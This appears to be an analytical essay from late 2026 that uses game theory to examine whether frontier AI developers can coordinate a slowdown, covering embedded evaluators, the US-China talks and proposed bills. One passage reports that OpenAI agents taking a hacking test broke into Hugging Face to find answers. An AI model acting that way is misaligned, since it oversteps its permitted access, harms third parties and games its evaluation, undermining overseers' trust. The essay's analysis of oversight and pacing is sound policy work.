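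Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the most capable public models. In September, Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch them. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Google's claim that the last of them ranks first on an independent index of coding agents.

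Estimates of the gaps between developers come partly from people with a stake in them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. He gave these figures while arguing that a six-week delay at Anthropic was substantial, and a short lead helps that argument. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead over China is larger, especially when judged by whether China could push the frontier forward by itself. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so Amodei's range also roughly indicates how far open-weight models trail.

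Developers' public models lag behind their internal ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. In September, five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. If a follower releases comparable models nine months after the leader, and the leader finishes each model four months before releasing it, the follower trails the leader's internal models by 13 months, minus its own delay between finishing and releasing.

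The observed configuration is intermediate, with a few rivals under weak common rules and followers that publish their weights. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) mentions frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Six companies also signed a White House accord in September, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. These promises concern how carefully a company develops AI but do not limit how fast it does so.

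### How much winning seems to be worth

President Trump talks as if the AI race were winner-takes-all. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing of an accord with tech companies, adding that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. "Super intelligence" is his official name for AI. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". In the game by Roussel and colleagues, these beliefs correspond to the largest advantage for the winner, which makes a joint pause hardest to reach.

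The commercial evidence points to a smaller advantage. Amodei says that Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos. Yet by September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) was describing Anthropic as winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row. So Anthropic kept the leading position despite a four-month delay, although it could use the model internally in the meantime. Competition for customers is also a poor guide to competition for a decisive advantage, which nobody has yet gained.

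Perceptions of the danger vary just as widely. Amodei said in 2025 that AI's future had a one in four chance of going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Trump calls the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

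*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates that a 25% chance of catastrophe makes the race a stag hunt if players think catastrophe is at least three times as bad as winning is good. Most people would probably accept that ratio for human extinction. But Amodei and Hubinger were estimating the danger from AI regardless of who builds it, while a company deciding whether to race needs to know how much its own racing adds to that danger.

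### Whether leads are growing

The best evidence on self-reinforcing leads comes from METR, an independent evaluator. In November it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Straits Times. This does not by itself mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors.

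Suppose Anthropic now makes as much progress in one month as it used to make in two. If a rival still moves at the old rate, the gap widens each year by what used to be a year's worth of progress. If the rival has sped up as much as Anthropic, the gap in capability stays the same, but a lead that used to take six months to close now takes three. The second case is quite possible. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", and Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, said Google was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

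Followers also gain from *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters reported in November that one US official saw this as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation but says it has never advocated a ban on open weights. A company might want this crackdown to protect its lead or because it worries about authoritarian governments, so the policy is weak evidence of its motive.

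### How well rivals can see each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. The main available remedy is the *embedded evaluator*, an outsider who has access similar to an employee's and checks whether a developer follows its stated practices. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators in September.

According to thezvi, neither has fully delivered, because full access would expose their intellectual property. Similarly, for METR's November assessment, Anthropic gave METR internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. Payment is another problem, because an evaluator with a lot of money at stake may hesitate to publish bad news. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion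 over five years to act as an evaluator.

Verification between countries is harder still. Amodei offers the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles, as a precedent for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside much like one where it is answering customers' questions. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

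Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has proposed that developers let competitors examine their models before release, which would make each developer's capabilities more visible to its rivals. He also thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases while research continues might reduce visibility, because rivals would learn about new capabilities later and have more reason to fear that another developer was secretly pulling ahead.

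### The calls for restraint

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures at first (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and later 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed this request, but the ability to slow down is easier to endorse than an actual slowdown.

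Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and broke into Hugging Face because they believed it held some of the answers. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

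His plan has three steps. First, each company admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he wants a waiver from antitrust law to allow this. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The heads of rival companies broadly agreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted embedded evaluators and said companies could start without legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the plan to the standards body he had proposed in July, which would test frontier models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Microsoft's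 Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but warned against control by a handful of companies.

Governments were much less receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

### Who actually slowed down

| Developer | Signs of slowing | Signs of carrying on |
|---|---|---|
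| Anthropic | Moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January; barred new frontier models from capabilities research for 14 days; paused general release of new frontier models | Released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November |
| OpenAI | Paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks; reportedly put its largest planned training run on hold | Released GPT-6 Astra in September |
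| Google | None known | Released four Gemini 4 models in October and November |

OpenAI paused Astra because of the Hugging Face incident, before Amodei published his essay. If the incident convinced OpenAI that the danger was greater than it had thought, the pause fits *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which a higher hazard favours pacing. But the pause was short and ended in a release, so it is only weak evidence against *Strategic Preemption*, which predicts that warnings fail.

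The clearest slowdown after Amodei's essay was at his own company, Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a business risk in an October filing to investors. Misleading investors carries legal penalties, so the delay is probably real. But it is only six weeks, about half of a three-month lead over an American rival and between an eighth and a quarter of Amodei's estimate of the lead over China.

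Anthropic also commits to less on its own than it wants required of all developers. It waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, while Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. One would expect this difference from a company that fears losing ground to competitors, but also from one that wants credit for restraint without giving up much.

### Common rules or protection for incumbents

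Critics think a cartel is forming. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies and help established ones such as Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that if rules covered only frontier AI, the incumbents could write them and shut others out. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doubts that the industry should police itself.

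The specific rules that companies support are more informative than their general appeals for government action. A company that only wanted protection would presumably welcome a federal law that replaced stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. In passages quoted by thezvi, Amodei instead argues that states should be able to set stricter rules than the federal ones, and that complying with the federal rules should not protect a company from liability. OpenAI's record is more mixed. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points to its efforts to weaken or defeat bills for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI has since accepted evaluators voluntarily.

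Some of the people calling for restraint have given up their jobs, and it is hard to see how resigning would protect an incumbent. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. A colleague, Jon Benton, had quit shortly before, saying that AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm can favour limits on the whole industry out of self-interest. This motive can easily coexist with concern about safety, since the same limits could reduce the danger and raise the leaders' profits. Whether they also keep out entrants depends on how the law is written, for instance whether its requirements grow with a company's size and the capability of its models.

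### How companies promote the race with China

Bessent's objection to pausing is that China would not. American technology companies have spent years encouraging this view, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would leave the US behind Chinese competitors. In 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI attended Trump's inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "must win the AI war".

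Several of these advocates had money at stake. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive argues that either America or its adversaries will own AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an influential essay urging a trillion-dollar effort to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

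This evidence shows who gains from the idea of a race, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, is one of the organisations that helped shape American policy on the subject.

The history does not fit neatly with the two-country games, which treat the value of winning as given, because the players, or companies inside them, have been working to raise it. Amodei has long warned that China could overtake the US if it built powerful AI first. Such warnings may have made it harder for him to persuade Washington to slow down in 2026.

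His plan also combines a slowdown with tighter controls on chips for China. The New Indian Express applies the model by Roussel and colleagues to this combination and concludes that he expects "subversion", where the leader would pause but the laggard would not. In the model, a wider gap can also make the laggard less willing to join a pause, so chip controls might both protect the American lead and make an agreement harder to reach.

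### What governments are doing

During President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments confirmed this in nearly identical words, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said in November that the two governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He later said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

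None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters if deterrence depends on threats of sabotage. Shared testing methods might also bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together.

Congress could change the configuration more directly. Its members have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a fourth proposal, which would go much further.

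| Proposal | Distinctive provision | Arrangement it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | A few rivals under light common rules |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Several developers, with one authority over deployment |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | A few rivals under enforced pacing |
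| Sanders and Casar's plan | A permanent ban on superintelligence | No developer beyond a fixed limit |

None of them would create a single national project. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

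*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But 56 senators are too few to override a veto, and AP notes that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Lawmakers of both parties want stricter controls on chip exports to China. The next Congress could therefore slow American developers and intensify the contest with China in the same year.

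### Why a good fit proves little

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described companies that wanted to slow down but would fall too far behind if they did so alone. Players behave this way in a prisoner's dilemma, and also in a stag hunt if they don't trust each other. In both games, they would welcome rules that bind everyone.

Suppose someone thinks AI development is equally likely to be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt with little trust, and expects companies to keep racing 90% of the time in the first and 80% of the time in the second. Seeing them race should raise the probability of a prisoner's dilemma only from 50% to 53%.

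Other observations are just as ambiguous. Google might have been taking advantage of Anthropic's restraint with its releases in October and November, as a rival would in chicken, but it may have planned them months before. Anthropic's delay looks like a concession to rivals, which a prisoner's dilemma rules out, but Anthropic says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, so the delay might have been worthwhile whatever anyone else did.

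Analysts can also make almost any behaviour an equilibrium by choosing the payoffs after the event. A fairer test would use a prediction made in advance, such as how a company would act if it were certain its rival had stopped. It would keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma but stop in a stag hunt. No frontier developer has yet faced that choice, because none has been able to verify that a rival has stopped.
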